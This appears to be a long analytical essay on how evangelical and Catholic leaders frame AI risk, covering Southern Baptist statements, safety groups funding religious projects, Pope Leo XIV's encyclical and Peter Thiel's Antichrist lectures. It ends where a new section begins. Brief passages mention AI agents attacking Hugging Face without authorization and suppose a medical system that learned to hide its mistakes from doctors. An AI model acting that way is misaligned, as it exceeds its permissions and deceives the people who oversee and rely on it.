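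Unlike the Southern Baptist texts, the letter never uses the phrase "image of God" or the word "dignity". It refers to God mainly as having put Trump in office "for such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. Moore and Rodriguez base their case that AI is dangerous on the views of hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, along with Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Much of the letter is therefore technocratic risk language signed by pastors. If it persuaded any evangelicals, the reason may have been who signed it, so it would be weak evidence for the dignity framing. The letter is the only one of these documents that warns of losing control of AI, so none of them connects that risk to dignity.

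### The Brentwood Statement

Southern Baptist leaders took up AI again in April 2026, when Lifeway, the denomination's publisher, invited pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist agency to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee. In June, Lifeway published the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) with the support of the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries and of the ERLC. Jason Thacker, a Southern Seminary professor who was the ERLC's creative director when it released the 2019 statement, was the principal drafter. According to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026), Lifeway issued the statement alongside its research on churchgoers' worries about AI.

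The drafters again start from the premise that human dignity comes from God and not from what people contribute, and they conclude that spiritual care is work for human beings. They tell ministers to be open about their use of AI, check what it produces, reject plagiarism, and be extremely careful about giving it personal data. Ministers may use AI to augment their work, but it should not replace counselling, mentoring or missionaries. The drafters ask nothing of governments or AI companies.

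The guide to sermon preparation again leaves out loss of control, which had worried Moore and Rodriguez in their letter to Trump a year earlier. It uses "control" to mean either God's control of "all things, including the development of AI" or a minister's control over sermons he has uploaded. This is only weak evidence that its drafters dismiss the danger, because a sermon guide is an odd place to discuss superintelligence. But the ERLC's 2025 guide has the same emphasis, and begins with God's sovereign control over "even the most advanced AI systems".

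Southern Baptists at the state level have kept to the older theme. The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) reported that the Alabama convention adopted a resolution on AI in November. The headline of Yaffee's (2026) coverage, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, would also fit the 2019 statement.

### Whether safety groups are borrowing religious voices

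Perrigo reported that representatives of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from advanced AI, had passed the letter to journalists. The institute also hosts the letter and its list of signers on its website. Both accelerationists and uneasy supporters of AI safety could object, with support from these facts, that campaigners found their secular worry didn't move conservatives, so they looked for pastors to voice it.

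The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* has since offered up to $1.5 million in grants, most likely between $30,000 and $300,000 each. The sixteen winning projects include at least four for evangelicals, including one by The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, and one at Wheaton College. The institute also backs a religious education project that is starting in mosques and in evangelical churches in Southern California, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

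Applicants for the religious grants had to name moral "red lines". The institute let them choose the lines, but gave as an example the sentence about uncontrollable machines from the letter to Trump, which it had helped to publicize.

Campaigners openly seek such allies for their political influence. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told Chow that faith leaders have a real impact on members of Congress whose faith guides them, especially on the right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, and that the videos it backs don't always discuss those fears.

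In a discussion of *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many supporters of AI safety write, a commenter objected that nobody there should try "to manipulate religious beliefs we don't share". The commenter also thought such an attempt would fail, because many evangelicals have heard similar arguments in their own communities and learned to distrust the people who make them.

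People usually reply that these churches were worried long before the alliance. Russell Moore, then the ERLC's president, said in 2019 that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. More than a decade earlier, as a professor, he had asked his students whether a church could baptize a robot. Southern Baptists also produced the 2019 statement and the 2023 resolution, and there is no sign in the record that a safety group was involved in either.

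This reply works for concern about AI in general, but it's much less convincing for the fear that machines will escape human control, which appears in neither document. In 2023 the evangelical ministry Denison Forum did take up the call for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, in *AI moratorium of 6 months requested by 1000 experts*. But the Future of Life Institute had organized that call too, and the ministry's example of why a pause was needed was job loss.

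Still, the pastors seem to be expressing their own views. They wrote that the AI revolution must not slow down and that America has no alternative to winning the race, which an institute that had asked for a pause would be unlikely to write. Johnnie Moore's complaint about nuclear policy also sounds like his own. The grant winners have kept their own priorities as well. The Gospel Coalition plans to address "theologically sound use of AI" in podcasts and conferences, and the Wheaton project is a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. Both are closer to the Brentwood Statement than to a warning about extinction. The evidence is consistent with an institute that looks for religious leaders who partly agree with it, pays for some of their work and publicizes what it likes. That can distort outsiders' impression of what evangelicals fear most, even if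 everyone involved is sincere.

### Takeover and opportunity in 2026

By September 2026 evangelical writers had other reasons to discuss loss of control. AI agents had attacked the development platform Hugging Face without authorization in July, a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and the heads of several AI companies had backed a slowdown. Russell Moore is the evangelical leader whose emphasis most clearly moved towards loss of control. In *A New Era of AI Is Here* (2024), he warned that the church wasn't ready for AI, citing among other examples a chatbot "priest" that lost its clerical title after teaching that baptisms could be done with Gatorade. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), he asked why nobody cared that AI chief executives agreed their systems were almost beyond human control.

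Eileen Monte (2026), in *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, wrote about the same estimate of extinction for Baptist News Global, a site with a more moderate readership. Both writers started from what people inside the AI companies were saying. Either headline could have run in a secular magazine, which suggests that technocratic risk language can reach Baptists, or at least those who write for them, without much translation.

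Other Christians were less convinced. *AI takeover*, an article in the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now, draws on interviews with Christian scientists and ministers. Gavin Merrifield, head of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt of the AI Christian Partnership thought talk of extinction was overblown, but that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Two ministers, David Wilkinson and Mike Jackson, compared the AI boom to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which people build a tower to make a name for themselves and God scatters them.

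The physicist David Watts went furthest, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth that depends on a materialist worldview. Faith may therefore not make people more afraid of AI, because a believer who thinks that minds are more than matter may conclude that no machine could be clever enough to take over. But that conclusion doesn't follow from the belief that humans are made in God's image. The 2019 signers held that humans are unique and still expected AI to surpass them in many abilities. Watts also suggested that superintelligent robots, if they did exist, would probably split into factions and destroy each other, which could still endanger the people living among them.

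In *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal on Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who linked AI to the Book of Revelation and told his congregation that "AI wants to be God." Hutchinson said that he was answering their questions, and that in about 50 years of preaching he had not seen greater anxiety about anything, even war. One pastor with a congregation of around 150 is evidence that the fear exists in some churches, but not of how common it is. This kind of preaching doesn't necessarily lead to political action either, because a listener who takes AI as a sign of the end times might demand a law, or might decide that prophecy is coming true and see no reason to try to stop it.

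Many prominent evangelicals emphasized AI's opportunities, though some also wanted limits. Walter Kim (2026), president of the National Association of Evangelicals, wrote in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that AI offers transformational improvements but that "We must shape AI before it shapes us." His organization had also joined a coalition urging Congress to restrict chatbots. Evangelicals also signed the cross-party Pro-Human AI Declaration that year. In September, an opinion piece in The Christian Post, *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), said that Jesus Christ has the final word and asked how Christians could use the technology to spread the gospel.

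Some of the optimists have a commercial interest. Steele Billings, president of Gloo AI, said in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* (2026) that Christians have a calling to shape AI. Gloo AI is part of a listed company that sells software and AI tools to churches. This enthusiasm also has critics within the church. Mere Orthodoxy's *American Evangelicals Long for the Embrace of the Machine God* argued that evangelicals crave certainty and that this is one reason AI attracts them.

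Christian engineers at technology companies have a more practical reason to take part. One engineer, Eastman, told Christianity Today that even if he were entirely convinced that humanity shouldn't develop AI, "as an individual there's no way I could stop it."

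## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

On 25 May 2026 Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, released *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". It followed a long Vatican note on AI from January 2025. The pope can teach with authority over every Catholic, while no evangelical leader can speak for all evangelicals about AI. Catholic thinkers have also developed the idea of dignity in more detail than most campaigners who use the word, so their teaching is a good place to check whether the idea can guide policy.

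### Whom an encyclical binds

Popes originally wrote encyclicals to bishops. Since John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* in 1963, they have often addressed encyclicals on social questions to all people of good will, though non-Catholics have no duty to accept them. Popes hardly ever use encyclicals for infallible declarations, but Catholics still owe the pope's teaching on faith and morals what canon law calls a "religious submission of the intellect and will".

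The encyclical's moral principles bind Catholics more strictly than its practical judgments do. Catholics aren't free to reject the principle that a person's worth doesn't depend on being useful. But whether a particular treaty or agency is the best way to protect people depends on facts about technology and politics. Theologians call judgments like this prudential, and Catholics may disagree with them after taking them seriously. A Catholic senator who dislikes regulation can therefore accept everything Leo teaches about dignity and still vote against an AI bill.

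### From the factory to the algorithm

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers, which began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists. He also held that workers may form associations, and that employers owe them a wage they can live on, even if hunger has driven them to accept less.

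Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. He said AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". This was before Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published their letter to President Trump later that month.

Leo's comparison of AI with the industrial revolution gives some idea of how he sees the danger. Nineteenth-century looms mostly did what their owners wanted, and workers suffered as a result. Many AI safety researchers worry instead that a machine will do something its owners never wanted. Both could happen, but a living wage and a trade union only help with harm that comes from the owners' aims.

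The encyclical has five chapters and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”*. Leo bases his argument on a human dignity that doesn't depend on performance. He also holds that technology is never neutral, a familiar theme in Catholic teaching. A video app built to maximize viewing time, for example, reflects a decision about what matters, no matter who uses it. He uses the Tower of Babel as a warning, as did the two British ministers who compared the AI boom to it. He criticizes technocratic power, asks for responsibility and transparency, discusses work, children and the family, and calls for people to "disarm" AI.

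Pope Leo XIV doesn't reject AI. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, describes his judgments on its promises and risks as measured. Giraud, in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, traces those judgments to older papal traditions and, as the title suggests, places Leo among neither the opponents of modern life nor the technology enthusiasts.

The encyclical's theology is more specifically Christian than the Southern Baptists' argument from the image of God, which Jews can share. In *Magnifica e ferita*, a set of notes from a lecture in the Italian town of Rieti, Spadaro (2026) finds the encyclical's high point in paragraph 231, where Leo puts the Incarnation, God's becoming a human being with a body, at the centre. Spadaro illustrates this with a story from nearby Greccio, where in 1223 Francis of Assisi asked a man to prepare a manger with hay, an ox and an ass. Francis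 already had faith and theology, Spadaro says, but he wanted something to see and touch in the company of other people.

A secular traditionalist can't accept all of that argument, though he may well agree that a child needs people physically present. Leo gives him another way to engage with the encyclical. Spadaro points to paragraphs 23 to 27, where the Pope describes the Church's social teaching as a shared search that draws on the human sciences as well as scripture.

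Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the launch. He works on the technical side of AI safety and is known for research on what happens inside neural networks. His presence is not evidence that Anthropic shaped the text, but a Catholic who distrusts AI companies might reasonably have wondered why he was there.

The Vatican continued to speak about AI after the encyclical, and by July it was stressing international cooperation, as The Catholic Herald reported in *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. Leo addressed Catholic legislators in August, and the US bishops have a task force on AI. These efforts may matter more politically than the encyclical itself, since few voters will read its 42,000 words and most Catholics who hear about them will do so from a priest, a bishop or the news.

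### Why the Vatican denies that AI thinks

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) gives a detailed account of what Catholics think AI is. Two Vatican offices, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued it with Pope Francis's approval. It is a note, which ranks below an encyclical.

It begins with a dispute over the word "intelligence". AI researchers usually define intelligence by what a system does. John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 workshop that launched the field, wanted machines to behave in ways that would be called intelligent in a human. Alan Turing's test likewise counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. The two offices object that this definition covers only the performance of certain intellectual tasks (paragraph 11). They argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, feelings, relationships,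 and a moral and religious sense. Their examples include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, and a friend who knows the right word to say (27).

An AI system has no body or childhood. It learns from data, including records of people's experiences, and the two offices consider this fundamentally different from growing up. They conclude that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think" (12).

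In Catholic teaching, soul and body form a single nature, so the body is part of the person (16). Some transhumanists hope to move people into computers by copying the contents of their brains. If the teaching is right, this is impossible, and a copy that talked like your grandmother would not be her. Many secular readers won't share the Catholic premise. Anyone who thinks a mind is a pattern of information will reject it, and the two offices offer such readers little besides scripture and the philosophical tradition.

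The argument works best as an account of what a person gets from another person. It explains why a chatbot can't replace a teacher who knows and cares about a pupil, however good its explanations are. It is much less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do. Paragraph 8 describes typical systems as "narrow", with specific and limited functions such as translating, answering questions and generating images, but even in January 2025 a single chatbot could do all of these. Paragraph 31 says AI has "inherent limitations" because it works by logic and mathematics, while paragraph 32 says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

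The two offices also acknowledge that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill at producing text and images (3). So a Catholic can accept their whole account of thinking and still expect machines to outperform humans at nearly every task, since a machine's capability doesn't depend on whether it really thinks.

### Superintelligence and the meaning of control

*Antiqua et Nova* introduces superintelligence early, in paragraph 9. The Vatican explains that many researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence, here meaning a system that matches humans, and that some think it could later surpass us. Some people fear that these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could eclipse the human person, while others welcome them. The Vatican does not take a side in this paragraph, and the next one turns to the meaning of "intelligence".

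Paragraph 3 is closer to what safety researchers worry about. AI can make certain choices on its own and find solutions its programmers didn't foresee, which raises questions about "ethical responsibility and human safety". Safety researchers start from the same observation and ask how an engineer could discover that a system had learned the wrong goal, and whether anyone could still correct it by then. Moral theology can explain why these technical questions matter, but it can't answer them.

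The two offices share another, less discussed concern with some safety researchers. The offices warn that human labour may lose its economic value as AI becomes more powerful (68). The researchers expect people to lose power this way, without any robot revolt, because governments and companies that no longer need workers have less reason to listen to them. The Vatican emphasises the worker's worth and the researchers emphasise who holds power, but both would welcome a law that kept people economically necessary.

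Elsewhere the two groups use the same words for different things.

| Word | Vatican usage | Usual meaning in AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A capacity of the whole person, including body, feeling and moral sense | The ability to complete tasks and reach goals, by whatever means |
| Human control | A person makes the decision and answers for it | People can correct or stop the system, even if it works against them |
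| Harm | Includes treating people as data or as a cost, even if they come to no physical harm | Mostly death, injury, or a lasting loss of power over the future |

The difference over control has practical consequences. The Vatican insists that human beings must make decisions about patients' treatment and never delegate them to AI (74). A hospital that let an AI system choose treatments by itself would break this rule, but a safety researcher might be fairly relaxed about it if staff could switch the system off at any moment. If a doctor made every decision but relied on a system that had learned to hide its mistakes, the hospital would formally obey the rule, yet the researcher would have good reason to be alarmed. Campaigners for "human control" could therefore win the support of both groups and later find that each wanted a different law.

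The word "technocratic" also causes confusion. The "technocratic paradigm" that Pope Francis criticized is a habit of judging everything, including people, by efficiency. The Vatican says it leads to a world in which "the cost of humanity must be cut" (68). An engineer who estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe is using technocratic risk language and may be trying to prevent disaster, but a Catholic who knows the word from Pope Francis may hear the estimate as another attempt to put a price on human life.

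### What conservatives can like, and what they may not

Leo's themes don't fit neatly into either American party. The family is the easiest theme for conservatives to agree with, and the Vatican's earlier note also contains much they could support. The note lists parents first among those it asks to take up the subject (5). It warns that heavy use of AI in schools could leave students less able to do things for themselves and more dependent on screens (81), and that surveillance can be used to control believers and how they express their faith (90). Protestant conservatives could agree with all of this without deferring to the pope.

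Limits on remaking human nature should also appeal to religious conservatives. The claim that body and soul are one gives them a reason to oppose transhumanism even if the technology were perfectly safe. Technocratic arguments about risk apply only to enhancements that are likely to go wrong.

Pope Pius XI gave the principle of subsidiarity its classic form in 1931, writing that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. American conservatives like it because it favours families, churches and local government over the federal government. Parents can cite it when they want a say over their children's chatbots, and state legislators can cite it against preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from regulating AI themselves.

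But subsidiarity also requires the larger body to help when the smaller one can't cope. No parish or county can inspect an AI model before a company releases it worldwide, and one country may not be able to stop a dangerous project in another. Subsidiarity can therefore lead a Catholic to support international governance. Leo supports it too, though many American conservatives dislike it. The 2025 note had already asked the international community to give high priority to workers' dignity and job security as AI enters the workplace (70).

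Conservatives disagree about economics. The Vatican warns that replacing workers with AI could bring "disproportionate benefit for the few" and poverty for many (68). It also fears a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy people get personalized preventive care and others struggle for basic services (76). A populist who wants to protect factory towns may welcome these warnings, but a business owner who wants few rules will probably hear a case for redistribution. The paragraph on AI's use of energy and water (96) also mentions carbon emissions, which won't help with many Republicans. Someone angry about a data centre's demand on the local water supply could still accept the part about energy and water.

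A campaigner who wants to use this teaching with conservatives will be tempted to quote only the parts about children and human nature. That message may work, but its success would be evidence for those Catholic themes and only weak evidence of how conservatives respond to the teaching as a whole.

### Is dignity too vague to guide policy?

The idea of dignity had critics long before the AI debate. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in a 2003 editorial, arguing that it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, their right to make their own choices. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying both appeal to dignity, and a word that supports opposite conclusions may add nothing to either argument. AI gives critics another example, since a company that sells chatbots to lonely people and a bishop who wants to ban the chatbots could both claim to be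 defending dignity.

Under the Vatican's rule on medical decisions, dignity forbids something that autonomy would allow. Suppose a patient understands the risks and asks for an AI system to choose her treatment without a doctor. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to let her have it. The Vatican also requires informed consent, but its rule against delegating the decision has no exception for a patient who consents. Macklin could reply that the rule is wrong, but she would then be accepting that dignity has a meaning and objecting to that meaning.

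The rule could also do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system working alone made fatal mistakes in 1% of cases and doctors made them in 2%. Keeping the decision with doctors would then mean one more death per hundred patients. Defenders can answer that a patient is owed someone who can be held to account. That is a serious answer, but the extra patient would still die, and anyone who argues from dignity should be ready to say how many such deaths would be too many.

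Germany's Constitutional Court faced this kind of conflict in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that shooting down the plane would violate the constitution's protection of human dignity by treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if it saved more lives than it took.

The Vatican's demands on AI vary a great deal in how much they would tell a legislator.

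| Demand in *Antiqua et Nova* | What a legislator could do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never delegate treatment decisions to AI (74) | Require a named clinician to decide | Whether approving a machine's recommendation in ten seconds counts |
| Don't ration care mainly by economic measures (75) | Ban some scoring systems | How much weight cost may have |
| Always be open about using AI in education and research (84) | Require disclosure | Whether spell-checking counts |
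| Have regulators watch for excessive surveillance (93) | Give an agency the job | Its powers, and the penalties |
| Don't let past behaviour deny people the chance to change (94) | Restrict "social scoring", the rating of people by their conduct | Whether banks and parole boards may look at someone's record |
| Don't let technology increasingly replace human work (70) | Very little as it stands | Which jobs, how fast, and who pays |

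The first and third demands are about as clear as many clauses in real bills, but the last is closer to an aspiration. Taken literally, the demand about past behaviour would cause as many problems for human judges and lenders as for algorithms, so a legislator would have to narrow it before using it.

Vagueness of this sort is common in law. Negligence depends on what a "reasonable" person would do, and courts have spent centuries working out what that means case by case. The word "safe" has the same problem. An engineer cannot apply a bill that requires AI to be safe until somebody names a test and a passing score. The objection is fair against slogans about dignity, but it also applies to technocratic language without numbers.

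The dignity framing does fall short in setting technical thresholds. None of the six demands specifies how capable a model must be before it needs outside testing, or which test result should stop a company from training the next one. Someone has to set those thresholds, probably the experts whose language the dignity framing was supposed to replace.

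## Opposition on the American right: the quarrel with the Pope and the Christian case against slowing AI

Most of Pope Leo's critics on the American right disliked his wish for more political control over AI. They seldom disputed that human beings have a special dignity. The investor Peter Thiel, a Protestant, made the most elaborate religious case against slowing AI, arguing from the Bible that a world authority promising safety would be more dangerous than the technology. Campaigners who quote Leo to conservatives also face the difficulty that he and President Trump quarrelled publicly about a war before the encyclical on AI came out.

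### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, whose data-mining software American defence and intelligence agencies use. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco for the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity among people in technology. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes their contents in detail.

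In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who wins power over the world shortly before the end of history. Many Christians who dread AI assume that he would use it, but Thiel thinks he would suppress it, and called him "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel concluded from Matthew 24:6, where Jesus speaks of wars and rumours of wars, that the Antichrist will gain power by talking about Armageddon all the time. In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, Paul warns that destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel took peace and safety to be what the Antichrist will promise.

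The political argument is roughly that once people are convinced that nuclear weapons, climate change or AI will destroy them, they will accept an authority that can enforce a ban everywhere, because a ban in one country would only move the work to another. If that authority became a tyranny, its subjects would have nowhere to flee, and no outside power would be left to bring it down.

Thiel named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who he said wanted a world government to stop science: the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He thinks they are naively helping to build institutions that a tyrant could later take over. Lichtenberg explained in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) that Thiel doesn't accuse them of serving evil on purpose.

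He also thinks part of the system already exists. Tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions have made it hard for Americans to hide their money, and he linked this to Revelation 13:16–17, where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. He said the United States could be the *katechon*, a Greek word for the power that holds the Antichrist back, or it could become the centre of the one-world state. He offered no plan for resisting and told his listeners to think and choose for themselves.

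Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe then published the theory in First Things, a conservative religious journal. Their first essay was the magazine's second most popular article of 2025, according to Farrow's critical reply, *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026). Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", followed in July.

The July essay draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian and pacifist whom the world first loves and then obeys. Thiel and Wolfe could point out that a pope took the story seriously. According to extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), the future Benedict XVI opened a 1988 lecture in New York with Solovyov's Antichrist, who has a doctorate in theology. Thiel's interviewer in a conversation published by the Hoover Institution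 noted that both Benedict and Francis had recommended another novel about the Antichrist, by Robert Hugh Benson. The fear of a false saviour who seems kind is therefore well within Christian tradition, and Thiel adds the idea that such a figure can be seen in climate treaties and AI regulation.

By then he had also raised a secular objection to Leo. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, according to National Catholic Reporter, he said that the Pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". He argued that American policymakers might listen to the encyclical and Chinese leaders wouldn't, so it would slow only the American side of the race. The audience laughed, but the argument is common, and it doesn't depend on any claim about the Antichrist.

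### Invention as part of the human calling

Ten years before the lectures, Thiel had argued that faith is a reason to build. Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes his 2015 essay "Against Edenism", in which he traces the movement from chaos to order back to Genesis. He thinks "Judeo-Western optimism" involves far more confidence in people's ability to master nature and chance than the optimism of the atheist Enlightenment does. Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s katechon theology*, writes that Thiel believes technological advance is the enemy of tyranny.

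Christians can reach a similar conclusion without any theory of the end times. God is a maker, so people made in his image will make things too. In Genesis he tells them to fill the earth and subdue it. The Bible starts in a garden and ends in a city, which suggests that he doesn't want them to go back to Eden. Love of one's neighbour can also be a reason not to slow AI down. Patients with a fatal disease are neighbours too, and if AI would find a treatment, more of them will die with each year of delay.

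I think the point about patients is the hardest for religious supporters of slowing AI to answer, because it appeals to their own concern for persons.

The calling to invent applies to useful tools, however, and the 2019 evangelical signers had already welcomed AI in medicine. It doesn't settle whether people should invent any particular thing, and few Christians would extend it to a deadlier nerve gas. The verse about subduing the earth also supports the dominion argument against building a machine that nobody can control.

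### What the administration and its allies said

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, was the most complimentary. The day after the encyclical came out, he told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces", but that they sounded "very profound" (America, 2026). He added that moral principles never change, but how people apply them does. This is close to the Catholic distinction between binding principles and practical judgments, and it let him praise the Pope without promising any regulation. In Paris in February 2025, he had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

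Vance has ties to both men. He once worked for an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, and Thiel gave $15 million to a group backing his 2022 Senate campaign. In the 2025 lectures, Thiel worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped for more conflict between Vance and the Pope, because he fears any fusion of church and state.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, agreed with Leo that AI must serve human dignity. He then asked how anyone would stop governments from using sweeping powers over AI to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem", using the researchers' term for getting AI systems to do what people intend. The conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) backed him. Its vice president, Dan Schneider, said the Biden administration had already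 used one crisis after another to censor Americans on social media.

Sacks's argument suits Republicans, most of whom already doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. It is much stronger against some rules than others. An agency that could license AI models might refuse a licence to one whose politics it disliked. A law requiring a company to test whether its system helps people make bioweapons gives officials far less power to abuse. Governments can also buy AI and use it for surveillance without regulating it. But Sacks could oppose Leo's politics without rejecting anything Leo said about dignity, so a campaigner who persuades conservatives that AI threatens dignity still has to persuade them to trust a regulator.

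The encyclical doesn't seem to have changed the administration's policy. Four days before it appeared, Trump had put off signing an executive order on AI because he feared that regulation would slow American companies in the race with China. Politico reported that Sacks had been a leading opponent of signing it. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was blunter than Vance or Sacks, telling Fox Business that he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope", according to *‘The Grand Humbling’* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that openly supports the Pope.

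The newsletter also includes criticism from conservatives outside the government. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan before leaving the White House, thought the main issue was that machines are becoming smarter than people at the things people value most, which he called "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He thought Leo had avoided this issue by insisting that AI can't "really" do one thing or another.

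Leo has an answer, since he holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on performance. But Ball, a well-informed conservative, also complained that the encyclical put the Church in the role of a "European technocratic regulatory advocate", though it is a long work of theology and moral teaching. Some listeners evidently judge a message by the policy it recommends, even when it uses religious language.

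Some on the religious right found Leo too hostile to AI, but other critics wanted something more religious or more radical. Raymond Arroyo, a Catholic broadcaster, complained that Leo seldom mentioned sin. Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute, who is Jewish, admired the encyclical but thought Leo had defined AI mostly by what it isn't. Matthew Walther, who edits a Catholic magazine, found Leo too friendly to AI, which he called "unambiguously evil" and wanted the Church to resist outright.

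### How Thiel's argument fares against Christian replies

Thiel's Rome lectures embarrassed some of his hosts, and the Catholic universities first associated with them denied any official involvement. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, titled his response "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?", according to *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*, a post on The Nerd Reich, a blog hostile to Thiel.

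Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group, took Thiel more seriously. In The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), he agreed that the Antichrist may come as a comforting administrator. But he objected that Thiel exempts what he is building from this warning. He wrote that "the warning and the instrument are in the same hands," because Palantir's systems are among the most powerful surveillance tools in the Western world.

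Maginnis's objection is better than the one Lichtenberg emphasizes, that the theory conveniently condemns everybody who wants to regulate Thiel's investments. An argument can be right even if an investor profits from it. Maginnis challenges the argument itself, because if concentrated power is the danger, a company that can watch everyone should worry Thiel as much as a treaty does.

His use of scripture is also selective. He cites the mark of the beast from Revelation 13, but in the verse just before it, an image of the beast comes to life, speaks, and has those who refuse to worship it killed. A preacher could easily apply that chapter to AI companies. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who told his congregation that AI wants to be God, used Revelation in roughly that way. And even if the Antichrist will promise safety, people who promise safety aren't necessarily helping him,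 since doctors, fire brigades and companies that sell surveillance software promise it too.

Solovyov's ending is also awkward for Thiel. His Antichrist offers the Catholics, the Orthodox and the Protestants what each has always wanted, and most of them accept. Elder John, who leads the remaining Orthodox, then asks the Antichrist what he believes about Christ, and he can't answer. This tests his faith, not his plans for world peace. Leo would pass easily, since he put the Incarnation at the centre of his encyclical.

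Thiel's fear of a single authority that nobody can escape is the part of his argument that survives, and it doesn't depend on the Bible. The economist Bryan Caplan made a secular version of the argument in 2008, warning that a world government could make totalitarianism permanent. His warning appeared in a book co-edited by Bostrom, whom Thiel calls a "legionnaire". Anyone who proposes a worldwide ban on superintelligence should be able to say who would enforce it, what else the enforcers could do, and how people could get rid of them.

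But most of what religious conservatives ask for falls far short of a world state. A Utah law on chatbots or a federal testing requirement would leave other governments free to do as they like, and countries have signed treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer without giving up their independence. Thiel's fear can also be a reason to slow down, because if superintelligence gave its owner overwhelming power, the winner of the race could become the unrivalled ruler he fears.

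Thiel's argument about China has a related weakness. It is a sound objection to the United States stopping while China carries on. The obvious remedy is an agreement that binds both countries, and Leo has called for international cooperation. But Thiel's lectures treat worldwide agreements as steps towards the Antichrist. Together, his two arguments rule out slowing down either alone or jointly, which leaves only racing. Whether China would keep an agreement is a fair question. Xi Jinping has called for global governance of AI, and Catholic observers disagree about whether he means it, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. A Christian who rejects Thiel's theology may still share his view of the race. Maginnis, despite his criticism, also insists that America must beat Beijing.

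Lichtenberg also complains that the theory shuts down debate, since nobody can bargain over the details of a law with people who think it serves the Antichrist. That is true of listeners who accept the whole theory, but it is unclear how many do. A popular article in First Things shows that its readers are curious, but not that they agree.

### The quarrel over Iran and the Pope's ratings

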